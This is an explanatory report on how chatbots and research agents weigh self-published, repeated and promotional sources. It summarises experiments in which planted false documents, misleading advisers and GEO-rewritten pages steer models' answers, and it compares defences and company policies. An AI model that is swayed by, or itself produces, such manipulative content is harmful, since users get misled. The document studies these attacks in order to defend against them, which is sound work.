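In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether a model's answer depends on who supplied the information. They used 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with between 3 and 72 billion parameters.

Each model saw two tables about the same invented person, building or event that differed in one detail, such as a nationality, and had to choose between the versions. There were 7,440 pairs. The team also invented the sources, which were government agencies, newspapers, named individuals and social media accounts such as @GrantedMortal7505. The models therefore couldn't have learned the answers or any source's reputation in training.

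The measure is the change in a model's answer when the sources appear:

SP = P(A, with sources) − P(A, without sources)

Suppose the probability that the model assigns to answer A, P(A), is 52% when neither table has a source, and 70% when the table supporting A comes from a government agency and the other from a social media account. The source preference, SP, is then 18 percentage points in favour of the agency. Subtracting the 52% removes any preference the model has for the answer itself. Because models often favour whichever option comes first, the team also showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

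All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one marked as having none. When both tables had sources, the models overall ranked government first and newspapers second, with individuals and social media accounts below them. Eleven models ranked both government and newspapers above both individuals and social media accounts. Models also favoured sources with higher circulation or more followers, while an academic title made only a small difference.

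The models produced this ranking from names alone, since none of the agencies or newspapers existed. The ranking is a reasonable rule of thumb for a birth date, but it ignores the sources' interests. Schuster and colleagues point out that lobbyists can influence institutions and that marginalised people are sometimes more credible than the official view. A model might trust an "Institute for Automation Readiness" over a critic's blog post about the Marlow Ladder, even if the consultant had founded the institute.

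The best answer to most of these questions would have been that there was no way to tell. When the team added "Can't be answered" as an option and gave the models no sources, eight of the 13 assigned that option a probability below 10%.

### Saying it twice

Schuster and colleagues then gave the weaker side more support. A government agency supplied one table, and social media accounts supplied the conflicting table in three arrangements.

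| Support for the social media version | Average change in preference | Version that models then favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.9 points | Social media |
| Two accounts named above a single table | 6.2 points | Government |
| One account, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 points | Social media |

Repeating the table reversed the ranking even without a second account, while adding a second account without repeating the table made little difference. Someone counting sources would have given weight to the second account and not to the repetition. Even a repeated table with no source usually ranked above a single table that had one.

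This is the repetition effect occurring when the model answers, and it would favour thirteen documents by one consultant over one report by a critic. But the test used exact copies, so it doesn't show whether reworded papers like the consultant's have the same effect. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, and a chatbot that compared the tables before answering might notice that two were identical.

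Telling the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow task, worked better. The team kept an unchanged copy of Gemma 3 4B as a "teacher" and trained a second copy, the "student", to minimise this loss:

L = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

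D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. In both terms, the teacher saw each table only once, so when a table appeared twice, the student had to give the same answer the teacher gave when it appeared once.

The training examples involved newspapers and individuals, while the test used government agencies and social media accounts. When an agency competed with a repeated table with no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.55 points. The student model kept 72.5% of the original preference for the agency. Against a repeated social media table, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points.

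These figures come from one of the smallest models in the study, which was both fine-tuned and instructed to consider credibility. Schuster and colleagues don't know whether the method would work on real search results. The figures do at least show that developers can train a model to discount repetition without making it ignore sources.

### Who stands to gain

Those tests did not include speakers with something to sell. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, studied whether models take a speaker's motives into account.

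In the first experiment, two players estimate the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow dots. One player then either receives a number from the other as advice or spies on the other's actual answer. Like people, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved their estimates further towards a number they had spied on than towards one offered as advice. They also took more notice of the other player when the rewards encouraged cooperation. Asking them to reason step by step made them more easily influenced in both cases.

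Next, ten models judged recommendations about finance, property and medicine. The speakers differed in how close they were to the listener and how much they earned from the recommendation, and the model knew both. Wu and colleagues compared the results with a formula for how much a speaker would want the listener to follow the advice:

R = λ × (listener's gain) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's gain)

λ runs from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one. Suppose a sale would earn a consultant 10 and leave the client 5 worse off. With λ at 0.9, R is −3.5, so the consultant has reason to keep quiet. With λ at 0.2, R is 7, and the consultant recommends the product anyway. So a recommendation from the more altruistic consultant is much better evidence that the product is good.

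The team asked each model separately how much it trusted the speakers, how attractive the payments were, and how good the recommended option seemed. They then used a formula to calculate what the last answer should have been, given the other two, and compared the results with the model's actual answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that the answers rose and fell exactly as the formula predicted, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated to the predictions. GPT-4o scored 0.91, Llama 3.3 70B 0.88, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.85 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.79. Models trained to reason at length did worse, with about 0.7 for OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. The three smallest models scored between 0.29 and 0.61.

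#### Three hundred real sponsorships

The results were much worse with real advertising. Wu and colleagues took transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the brand names, and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B the same kinds of questions. The correlations ranged from −0.01 to 0.19. Reminding the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the highest correlation to 0.31. Even with the reminder, the models generally did better on the shortest transcripts than on the longest, perhaps because longer transcripts contain more distracting detail.

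The low correlation shows that the models' ratings hardly depended on their own judgments of who was trustworthy and who was being paid. It doesn't prove that the models accepted the advertisements' claims. A model that gave every sponsored product the same poor rating would also score about zero. The models may also have used sensible clues about the products that the formula leaves out.

The earlier test showed the model the payment as a number. A sponsor's script surrounds the payment with jokes, anecdotes and product features, and a Marlow Ladder paper might not mention money at all. The sponsorship test is therefore the closer comparison, but its three models date from 2024, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on newer models.

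#### Bad advice for newer models

In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a different problem. They used Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8 as agents. The agents had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, pick the best deal from listings that included a scam, or choose the code change that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5 played an adviser that sent them suggestions and had secret instructions to either help or mislead. The agents knew only that the suggestions came from outside.

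The agents succeeded in about 71% of tasks without advice, 91% with helpful advice and 31% with harmful advice. Being good at a task did little to protect an agent from harmful advice. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate fell by 75 points on the website tasks but only 10 on the code tasks. Results for individual models are rough because there were only four website tasks and ten of each other kind.

The team also had the agents rate each suggested action from −1 for harmful to 1 for ideal. All six models rated harmful suggestions below zero on average and helpful ones above zero, so they could usually tell the difference when asked. Robinson and colleagues then built a program that uses these ratings to decide when an agent should ignore its adviser. With it, agents given harmful advice performed about as well as agents given no advice, and agents given good advice kept most of the benefit.

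Unlike a malicious adviser, the consultant doesn't want readers to fail. A self-interested claim is probably harder to spot than a harmful suggestion, because it may be true and following it may do no damage. The 40-point drop therefore can't be used to estimate how far promotional pages mislead a chatbot.

### Institution and style in long reports

Deep-research agents have more time to check a source, but they can still adopt a false claim. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) constructed a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks and had DeepSeek-V4 Pro write documents supporting it. The documents varied in style and in how authoritative the institution behind them appeared, and 5,933 remained after checks. They placed some of these among an agent's search results and counted how many finished reports endorsed the false conclusion, excluding those that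 only mentioned or refuted it.

They tested two open-source agent systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. They also tested Gemini Deep Research, which received the documents as local files while it searched the web. Without planted documents, none of the open-source agents' reports endorsed the false conclusions. With three, the results were:

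| Style and apparent authority | Open-source agents, average | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, high authority | 61.0% | 54% |
| Paper, medium authority | 57.7% | 46% |
| Paper, low authority | 46.2% | 8% |
| Blog, high authority | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article, high authority | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post, high authority | 37.5% | 28% |

For the open-source agents, style mattered more than institution. Going from a paper to a social media post lowered adoption by 23.5 points, while going from a high-authority institution to a low-authority one lowered it by 14.8. For Gemini, institution mattered more, with a gap of 46 points compared with 26 for style. An obscure consultant's paper might therefore do badly with Gemini and fairly well with the open-source agents.

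News articles did worse than blogs. This is compatible with the high rank of newspapers in the study by Schuster and colleagues, because here only the form of the writing changed, while the institution's authority stayed the same. The result concerns how credible the writing looks, and research papers look the most credible. The agents in effect made a similar mistake to the historians who relied on footnotes.

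The open-source agents' average adoption rate was 54.7% with one document and 58.3% with five, a much smaller increase than the repetition effect would suggest. One possible reason is that Schuster's models always saw an explicit contradiction, while an agent may find nothing that directly addresses a false conclusion, so one document is enough. Gemini's rate, however, rose from 27% with one document to 54% with three, then levelled off.

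When the documents arrived affected adoption more than how many there were. Adoption averaged 40.5% when they were available from the start, which left the agent time to find something better, and 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report.

Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with web search all classified as misleading, and three of those models also ran the agents. A model could therefore reject a document when asked to check it, but base a report on the same document when given a different task. For DeerFlow, an instruction to verify evidence reduced adoption from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 37–57%. Having another agent check the finished report sometimes helped more, but for one model the two measures together were less effective than either alone.

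### Self-interest that nobody points out

The consultant's papers look like research, name a source, and repeat one another, all of which raised a claim's weight in these experiments. An institutional name would raise it further. The consultant's interest in the Ladder would lower it only if the model detected that interest.

Models can take a source's self-interest into account when the question states it. The evidence that they do so unprompted is much weaker. The sponsorship test found almost no sign of it in models from 2024. Newer models recognised harmful suggestions and false documents when asked about them, but often used them anyway during a task. Exceptions include the Google AI Overview that attributed a bicycle brand's grand title to commercial promotion.

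A more direct test would use three versions of one Marlow Ladder paper. The first would state that the author sells Ladder assessments, the second would leave that fact to a separate page of the author's website, and the third would come from an author with nothing to sell. If a chatbot were more cautious only about the first version, it would be reacting to the disclosure rather than checking for a financial interest, and authors who did not mention their business would be trusted more than those who did.

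## Deciding how an answer should use self-published claims

A chatbot has to look for interests that authors don't disclose. It can't do this for every page it reads, since ChatGPT may consult 26 for a single question. It could reserve this check for the claims its answer depends on, especially when nearly every page about a term seems to come from one source, or when the user might spend money or risk their health based on the answer.

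### From a page to a sentence

A chatbot should first separate the claims on a page from one another. One Marlow Ladder paper might state that the Ladder has five steps, that companies on step four cut costs twice as fast as companies on step two, and that many companies use it. The paper is good evidence that the Ladder has five steps, but not for the other two claims.

It then needs the origin of each page that makes the claim. The clues are the same ones a data curator would use, and an operator with account data may find connections that don't show in the text, as the GEOHUNTER team did. But a claim's origin can differ from that of the page it appears on. If a trade magazine prints the cost figure from an interview with the consultant, the figure still comes from the consultant. The magazine is an independent source for something its reporter saw, such as how many people came to the consultant's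 talk.

Once the chatbot knows where the pages originated, it can count origins instead of pages. The thirteen documents then count as one source, and one link to them is enough, because most readers would take three links for three sources.

The chatbot should also check whether anyone else has used or tested the Ladder. A search for the name may return only the consultant's own work, so it helps to search for the consultant and the general problem too. Finding nothing would be a bad sign if the term were five years old, but not if it were coined two months ago, because nobody could reasonably expect a test that soon.

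To account for an author's self-interest, the chatbot can ask whether the author would have published the same claim if it were false. The consultant's praise fails that test, but an admission that the Ladder works badly for companies with fewer than 20 employees would deserve more weight, because it would lose the consultant customers.

The chatbot can then decide whether to state each claim, attribute it, warn about it or leave it out.

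| Claim | What the search found | What the answer should do |
|---|---|---|
| The Ladder has five steps | The consultant's own description | State it |
| The consultant coined the name | Deposits from April and no earlier use | Attribute the Ladder to the consultant, without claiming that nobody used the name before |
| Step-four companies cut costs twice as fast | A figure with no data behind it | Attribute it and warn the user, if they asked about costs |
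| Many companies use the Ladder | No company that says so | Leave it out |

It is often hard to choose between warning about a claim and leaving it out. A user who has already heard the cost figure needs the warning. Anyone else would learn a doubtful number from the warning, and might remember the number after forgetting that it was doubtful, as the Yale students' opinions suggest. A warning is more often right for a false health claim that is already spreading, because the user may encounter it elsewhere.

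### How Wikipedia handles the same problem

Wikipedia's editors, who have long dealt with people writing about themselves, reject most self-published sources under the site's verifiability policy, because anyone can put up a web page and claim to be an expert. They make an exception for established experts whose work in the same field has appeared in reliable, independent publications, but not for what these experts write about other living people.

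Editors may also use self-published sources for information about their authors. The claims must not be unduly self-serving or extraordinary, must not concern other people, and must be authentic beyond reasonable doubt. The article can't rely mainly on such sources. In an article about the consultant, the glossary could support a sentence about the five steps, but not one about cutting costs.

Wikipedia has a stricter test for whether a subject gets its own article. Under its general notability guideline, the subject needs significant coverage in reliable, independent sources, and editors usually treat several publications by one author or organisation as a single source. The consultant's thirteen documents would not count, because none of them is independent.

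Wikipedia treats self-publication and independence as separate questions, which is probably its most useful lesson for AI search. An engineer who tries the Ladder at work and blogs about the results is self-published but independent. A magazine with professional editors isn't independent on this subject if its owner sells Ladder assessments. A chatbot that marked down everything self-published would ignore the engineer's post, which may be the best evidence available.

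The notability test suits a chatbot less well. Wikipedia can omit the Marlow Ladder, but someone who asks a chatbot about it still needs an answer.

### Putting numbers on the evidence

Probability theory shows how much it matters to count origins. Suppose about one in ten frameworks like the Ladder does what its author promises. Before any evidence, the chance that the Ladder predicts which automation projects succeed is then 10%, or odds of 1 to 9.

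The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Bayes' rule says how to update:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

If a favourable report from an independent company is four times as likely when a framework works as when it doesn't, the report's likelihood ratio is 4. The ratios of independent reports multiply, but copies of a report add no further evidence.

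| Evidence | Odds that the Ladder works | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent reports | 1/9 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 113.8 | 99% |
| Five copies of one report | 1/9 × 4 = 0.44 | 31% |
| Praise from an author who would have published it either way | 1/9 × 1.2 = 0.13 | 12% |

The consultant's praise has a ratio of 1.2 rather than 1 because a few authors do give up on frameworks that fail. Even a ratio this weak can mislead a system that counts each page as separate evidence. Multiplying together the ratios for all thirteen documents gives 10.7, which would raise the probability from 10% to 54% even if nobody but the consultant had tried the Ladder.

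#### Where the ratios could come from

A researcher could estimate these ratios from old frameworks whose results are now known. In a hypothetical set of 500 frameworks, 50 worked and 450 didn't. Independent companies had published favourable reports on 32 of the 50 (64%) and 72 of the 450 (16%), a ratio of 4. Their own authors had praised 48 of the 50 (96%) and 360 of the 450 (80%), a ratio of 1.2.

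The same counts show why the formula works. Of the 104 frameworks with favourable independent reports, 32 (31%) worked, compared with 48 (12%) of the 408 praised by their own authors.

The real study would be much harder, because nobody has properly tested most frameworks and reviewers would disagree about which ones worked. The ratio would probably also differ between fields such as management advice and chemistry.

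#### Where the model breaks

The calculation is very sensitive to hidden copying. Suppose a report is favourable 80% of the time when a framework works and 20% of the time when it doesn't, which is again a ratio of 4. If there is a 10% chance that five favourable reports all come from one origin, their combined ratio is:

(0.9 × 0.8⁵ + 0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2⁵ + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 18

That gives a probability of 67% instead of 99%. A 50% chance of copying lowers it to 38%, and even a 1% chance lowers it to 94%. Five separate companies would hardly ever all praise a useless framework, but a single source could easily produce five favourable reports, so even a small chance of copying makes it a serious explanation for the agreement. Checking where the five reports came from may therefore be more useful than finding a sixth.

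The starting probability is also a guess. A single independent report raises a starting probability of 2% to 7.5%, 10% to 31%, and 30% to 63%. Companies that tried the Ladder and gave up may never write about it, so the available reports can be disproportionately favourable. If promoters learn that AI search rewards independent reports, some will pay for them, and the ratio will fall.

For these reasons, a chatbot shouldn't tell anyone that the Ladder has a 31% chance of working. The arithmetic is more useful to people who design or test chatbots, because it shows which mistakes matter most.

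### Three answers to one question

Imagine a manager who has just heard the consultant speak and asks a chatbot, "What is the Marlow Ladder, and does it really cut costs?" A credulous answer might be:

> The Marlow Ladder is a widely used five-step framework for measuring how ready a company is for automation. Research shows that companies on step four cut costs twice as fast as those on step two, so moving up the Ladder is a proven way to save money.

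The description of the scale is right, but "widely used" has no support, and "research shows" presents one interested person's figure as a finding of the field. The last clause adds a causal error that may not be in the papers. Companies on step four could be richer or better run, so moving up the scale might not cause the savings. Links to three of the papers would only make the answer look better supported.

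A dismissive answer goes wrong in the other direction:

> The Marlow Ladder is not a recognised framework. The term appears only in promotional material designed to manipulate AI systems, and its claims are false.

The manager still doesn't know what the talk was about. The chatbot has guessed at the consultant's purpose and treated a lack of evidence as evidence that the claims are false. If the manager later finds the eleven papers, he or she may find the chatbot's other warnings less believable.

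A well-attributed answer could be nearly as short:

> The Marlow Ladder is a five-step scale for judging how ready a company is for automation, proposed this year by a consultant who sells assessments based on it. The consultant says companies on step four cut costs twice as fast as those on step two, but there don't seem to be any published data behind that figure, or reports from companies that have tried the scale. It may still be a handy checklist. It would help to ask for the data and speak to a past client before paying for an assessment.

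From this answer, the manager learns what the Ladder is, who gains from it and what would settle the question. "There don't seem to be" is better than "there are no" because a search can miss things. If the manager had asked only what the Ladder was, the chatbot could have stopped after the second sentence.

The answer should depend on the current evidence and on what the user asks. If two companies publish their results, the chatbot can report those and drop the remark about missing reports. If a user asks only how to tell whether a company is ready for automation, the chatbot can leave out the Ladder, because better-tested methods exist. A user who asks for new ideas might want to hear about it, with the same attribution.

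### What the companies' rules cover

Google's rules mostly concern whether a page should appear at all. Google added the mention of AI answers on 15 May 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). Search Engine Land reports that Google previously defined spam as deceiving users or manipulating its systems "into ranking content highly". The definition now includes attempts to manipulate generative AI responses. PPC Land notes that the change applies existing rules and adds no new ones.

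Several of those rules might apply to a self-promotional corpus. Google prohibits generating many unhelpful pages mainly to manipulate rankings, creating several sites to hide how many pages there are, and publishing partner pages only so that they can link to one another. These rules depend on the publisher's purpose, so the thirteen documents could be spam or honest work from one spring. Google can lower a page's ranking or remove it, but neither penalty helps a chatbot describe a page that stays in the index.

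Google comes closer to weighing sources in its policy on site reputation. It normally presumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its site, but it may act when a third party publishes on a site mainly to benefit from that presumption. One of its examples is an unsigned article on a business publication's site, copied from a CBD oil marketplace and linking to it. Another is a freelancer's signed cooking feature on a news site, with clearly marked links that earn money. Google would probably act only against the first. Both have a commercial interest, but readers of the cooking feature can see this and can tell who is responsible for the text. The policy exempts sites built for user contributions, so it probably wouldn't stop the eleven papers from benefiting from a repository's reputation.

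OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by authority and gives no authority to quoted text or to the output of tools such as a web browser. A web page's instruction to call the Ladder an industry standard would therefore have no authority. But if the page only claimed that the Ladder is an industry standard, there would be no instruction to ignore, and the model would still have to decide whether to believe the claim.

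OpenAI has since reorganised the Model Spec, announcing the new version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with an older version and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged, although manipulation by third parties is now a separate risk category. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty in the new version includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of. That favours the well-attributed answer over the other two.

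The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution directs Claude to treat instructions inside documents and search results as information, not commands, and to be suitably sceptical of unreliable websites. It also asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence, even when this means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies, so an institution's name shouldn't settle a question. But the website hosting a Marlow Ladder preprint isn't obviously unreliable, and the model has to work out the consultant's interest for itself.

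### Defences that researchers have tested

In September 2026, two teams published tests of defences applied when a model answers a question. These defences assess a page by how it is written, not by who is responsible for it. The teams define the problem differently, which matters a lot for honest publishers.

#### Pages that add a false claim

In *Counter-GEO-Bench*, Zheng, Zhao and Yang (2026) tried to separate honest from dishonest optimisation. They started with 1,000 questions and five web pages for each. For each question, a language model rewrote one page in two ways, both with clearer structure and a more authoritative tone. The honest version kept every fact, while the dishonest version added a false claim with invented support. After automatic quality checks on the rewrites and then a human review, 247 questions remained.

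Three open models then answered the questions. An answer scored 1 if it asserted the false claim, 0.5 if it hedged or also gave the truth, and 0 if it was correct. The average score without a defence was 55.7%.

| Defence | Attack score | Flagged with a distorting page present | Flagged with the original page | Flagged with an honest rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | n/a | n/a | n/a |
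| Granite Guardian | 54.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 52.5% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| C-GEO Guard | 29.2% | 10.3% | 2.3% | 2.2% |

Granite Guardian and Llama Guard are general safety filters that screen for things like abuse and dangerous instructions, so a polite paragraph with a false statistic passes. With one of the models, Granite Guardian made 74 answers worse and only 57 better. Zheng and colleagues explain that the filter sometimes removed honest passages that contradicted the false claim.

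C-GEO Guard, the team's own filter, converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its content and style. It compares this list with the averages for eight kinds of distortion and drops the passage if it is too similar to any of them. Its training included honest rewrites as examples of what to keep. The filter left answers to questions without a false claim about as accurate as before.

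The flag rates are an example of a measured likelihood ratio, since a flag was about 4.5 times as common when a distorting page was present (10.3% versus 2.3%). If 1 in 100 passages on the web were distorting, a filter with these rates would flag about 10 of the 100 distorting passages in a sample of 10,000, along with 228 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only about 4% of the flags would be right. A flag would then be a good reason to look for a second source, but not to delete the passage.

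Flagging only a tenth of the distorting passages seems too little to halve the attack score. The team counted about 2,780 passages in each condition, or 11 per question, which suggests that the total includes passages from the four unchanged pages. If so, the filter caught far more than a tenth of the distorting text.

The filter also worked on pages that another model had rewritten, but when that model followed independently written instructions, the attack score fell by only 32%, from 50.6% to 34.4%. The team didn't test the filter on several coordinated pages, which a self-promotional corpus involves. They also didn't test it against authors who knew how it worked, and such authors would appear soon after any company deployed it.

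#### Pages that only look better

In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied rewrites that add no falsehoods. For each of 88 questions, they took ten pages and had each of seven GEO methods rewrite one of them, for a total of 616 tests. They counted an attack as successful if the answer cited the rewritten page.

GEO Defender is a defence with two parts. The first reorders the search results. The team trained it on sets of three pages (an original, its rewritten version and another relevant page) to rank both ordinary pages above the rewritten one. The second part is a list of rules for the model that composes the answer. Another model drew up these rules by comparing successful and failed defences in 36 practice cases. The rules describe warning signs and features that should protect an honest page.

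| Defence | Answers citing the rewritten page | Citations of other pages, compared with unaltered results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 87.8% |
| Filter for unusual wording | 50.0% | 87.7% |
| General warning in the prompt | 47.0% | 83.3% |
| GEO Defender | 6.2% | 94.1% |

These are averages for five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The filter for unusual wording did worse than chance as a detector, flagging 15 of the 616 rewritten pages (2.4%) and 252 of the 5,544 ordinary ones (4.5%).

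The general warning, which resembled a short version of the procedure above, was to prefer claims that other results supported, not to rely on a suspicious page alone, and not to cite a page just for being polished. It reduced citations of the rewritten pages by only about three points. With GPT-5.5, these citations fell from 45% to 36%, but citations of other pages also fell, from 90% to 72% of the normal number. The detailed rules alone reduced GPT-5.5's citations of rewritten pages to 10%, but it also lost many honest citations. The reordering alone worked equally well, with no loss of honest citations.

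This suggests that a sentence or two of general advice won't make a model weigh sources well. It doesn't show that asking models to compare sources is pointless. The rewritten pages were true to their originals, so comparing their facts with other pages couldn't expose them.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as an attack. A clinic that hires a writer to make an accurate page clearer has done much the same thing as the "attackers" here, and Li and colleagues accept that optimisation and manipulation use the same mechanism and differ only in intent. The 94.1% figure covers only pages that nobody had optimised. The fall from 50.3% to 6.2% of answers citing the page would harm the clinic. Some of the 50.3% would have cited the page without any rewriting, so the fall includes citations that the page had earned.

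By contrast, C-GEO Guard flagged honest rewrites no more often than original pages, which is fairer to publishers but stops fewer attacks. Neither defence would detect that thirteen honest-looking pages came from one consultant. An operator would need to group the pages by origin, as a curator can, or train the model to discount repetition, as Schuster and colleagues did.

### Does this entrench established institutions?

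Discounting self-published claims could disadvantage people without a publisher or a famous employer. Established institutions get independent coverage sooner, partly because they have press offices and contacts. If chatbots mainly repeat claims that have independent coverage, that advantage grows.

The same discount should apply to institutions. A large consultancy's report on its own framework is also a self-interested claim from one origin, and ten newspapers that reworded its press release add no independent evidence. Models currently tend to favour official-sounding names, so careful weighing might hurt some institutions more than it hurts the flood laboratory. Attributing a newcomer's claims, rather than excluding them, also lets readers learn about its work. A chatbot could explain "return debt", credit the laboratory, describe its survey of flooded households and add that nobody else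 seems to have measured return debt yet. The laboratory's data deserve more weight than an opinion would, because outsiders can check them.

Part of the objection still holds. Suppose the consultancy and the laboratory have equally good ideas, but in the first year five companies write about the consultancy's idea and nobody writes about the laboratory's. The consultancy's idea will score higher, and no fair adjustment can remove the difference, because there really is more evidence for it. The chatbot can at least call the laboratory's idea "untested" rather than "unproven", since many people hear "unproven" as a polite way of saying that something doesn't work.

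Martinez (2026) points out in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* that strict filters against promotion may penalise small publishers who legitimately describe their own products, while permissive filters favour whoever can produce the most content. Weaker filtering therefore wouldn't necessarily help small publishers, since a laboratory with two preprints and a dataset would do badly against a consultant with 590 pages.

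Martinez recommends judging a defence by its false positives and its effects on competition and the diversity of sources, as well as by the attacks it stops. As with wrongly rejected preprints, the false positives may be spread unevenly. A filter with a low overall error rate could still wrongly remove a much larger share of small publishers' pages than of large publishers' pages, and the operator would find out only by counting errors separately for each group.
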